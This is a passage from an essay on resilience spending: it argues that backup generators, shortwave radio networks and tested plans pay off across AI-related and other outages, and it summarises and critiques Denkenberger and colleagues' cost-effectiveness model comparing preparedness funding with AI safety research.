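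Preparedness has the advantage of being useful when no AI is involved. A generator at a waterworks runs just as well after a storm, a war or a botched software update. Suppose it costs 10 a year, would prevent 1,000 of harm in an AI campaign with a yearly chance of 0.5%, and would prevent 100 in some other outage with a yearly chance of 8%:

1,000 × 0.005 + 100 × 0.08 = 5 + 8 = 13

The two dangers together justify the generator, though neither would by itself. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) goes further, arguing that resilience should be a core part of any country's strategy for competing in AI.

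Denkenberger and colleagues modeled whether money would do more for humanity's long-term future if spent on preparing for the loss of industry or on safety research for AI that can match people at any task. They ran the model thousands of times with different plausible inputs. One version based its inputs partly on a poll at a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar, and the other used one author's own estimates. Both gave preparation roughly a 99% chance of being better value for the next dollar spent at the time. For the 30 millionth dollar, the chance was about 88% in the poll-based version and about even in the other.

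I wouldn't rely on those percentages. They are based on opinion and predate today's AI systems, and Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, which would benefit from the spending. The proposals themselves are more useful. They were cheap, such as tested plans and a shortwave radio network that could keep working when the grid failed. Protecting the American grid from solar storms and nuclear pulses alone would cost about $20 billion, and Denkenberger and his coauthors judged that storing years of food would be too expensive to compete with these measures. Even on their figures, a country with nine months of grain should probably pay for the radios, the printed lists and a generator at the waterworks before it buys a tenth month's supply.
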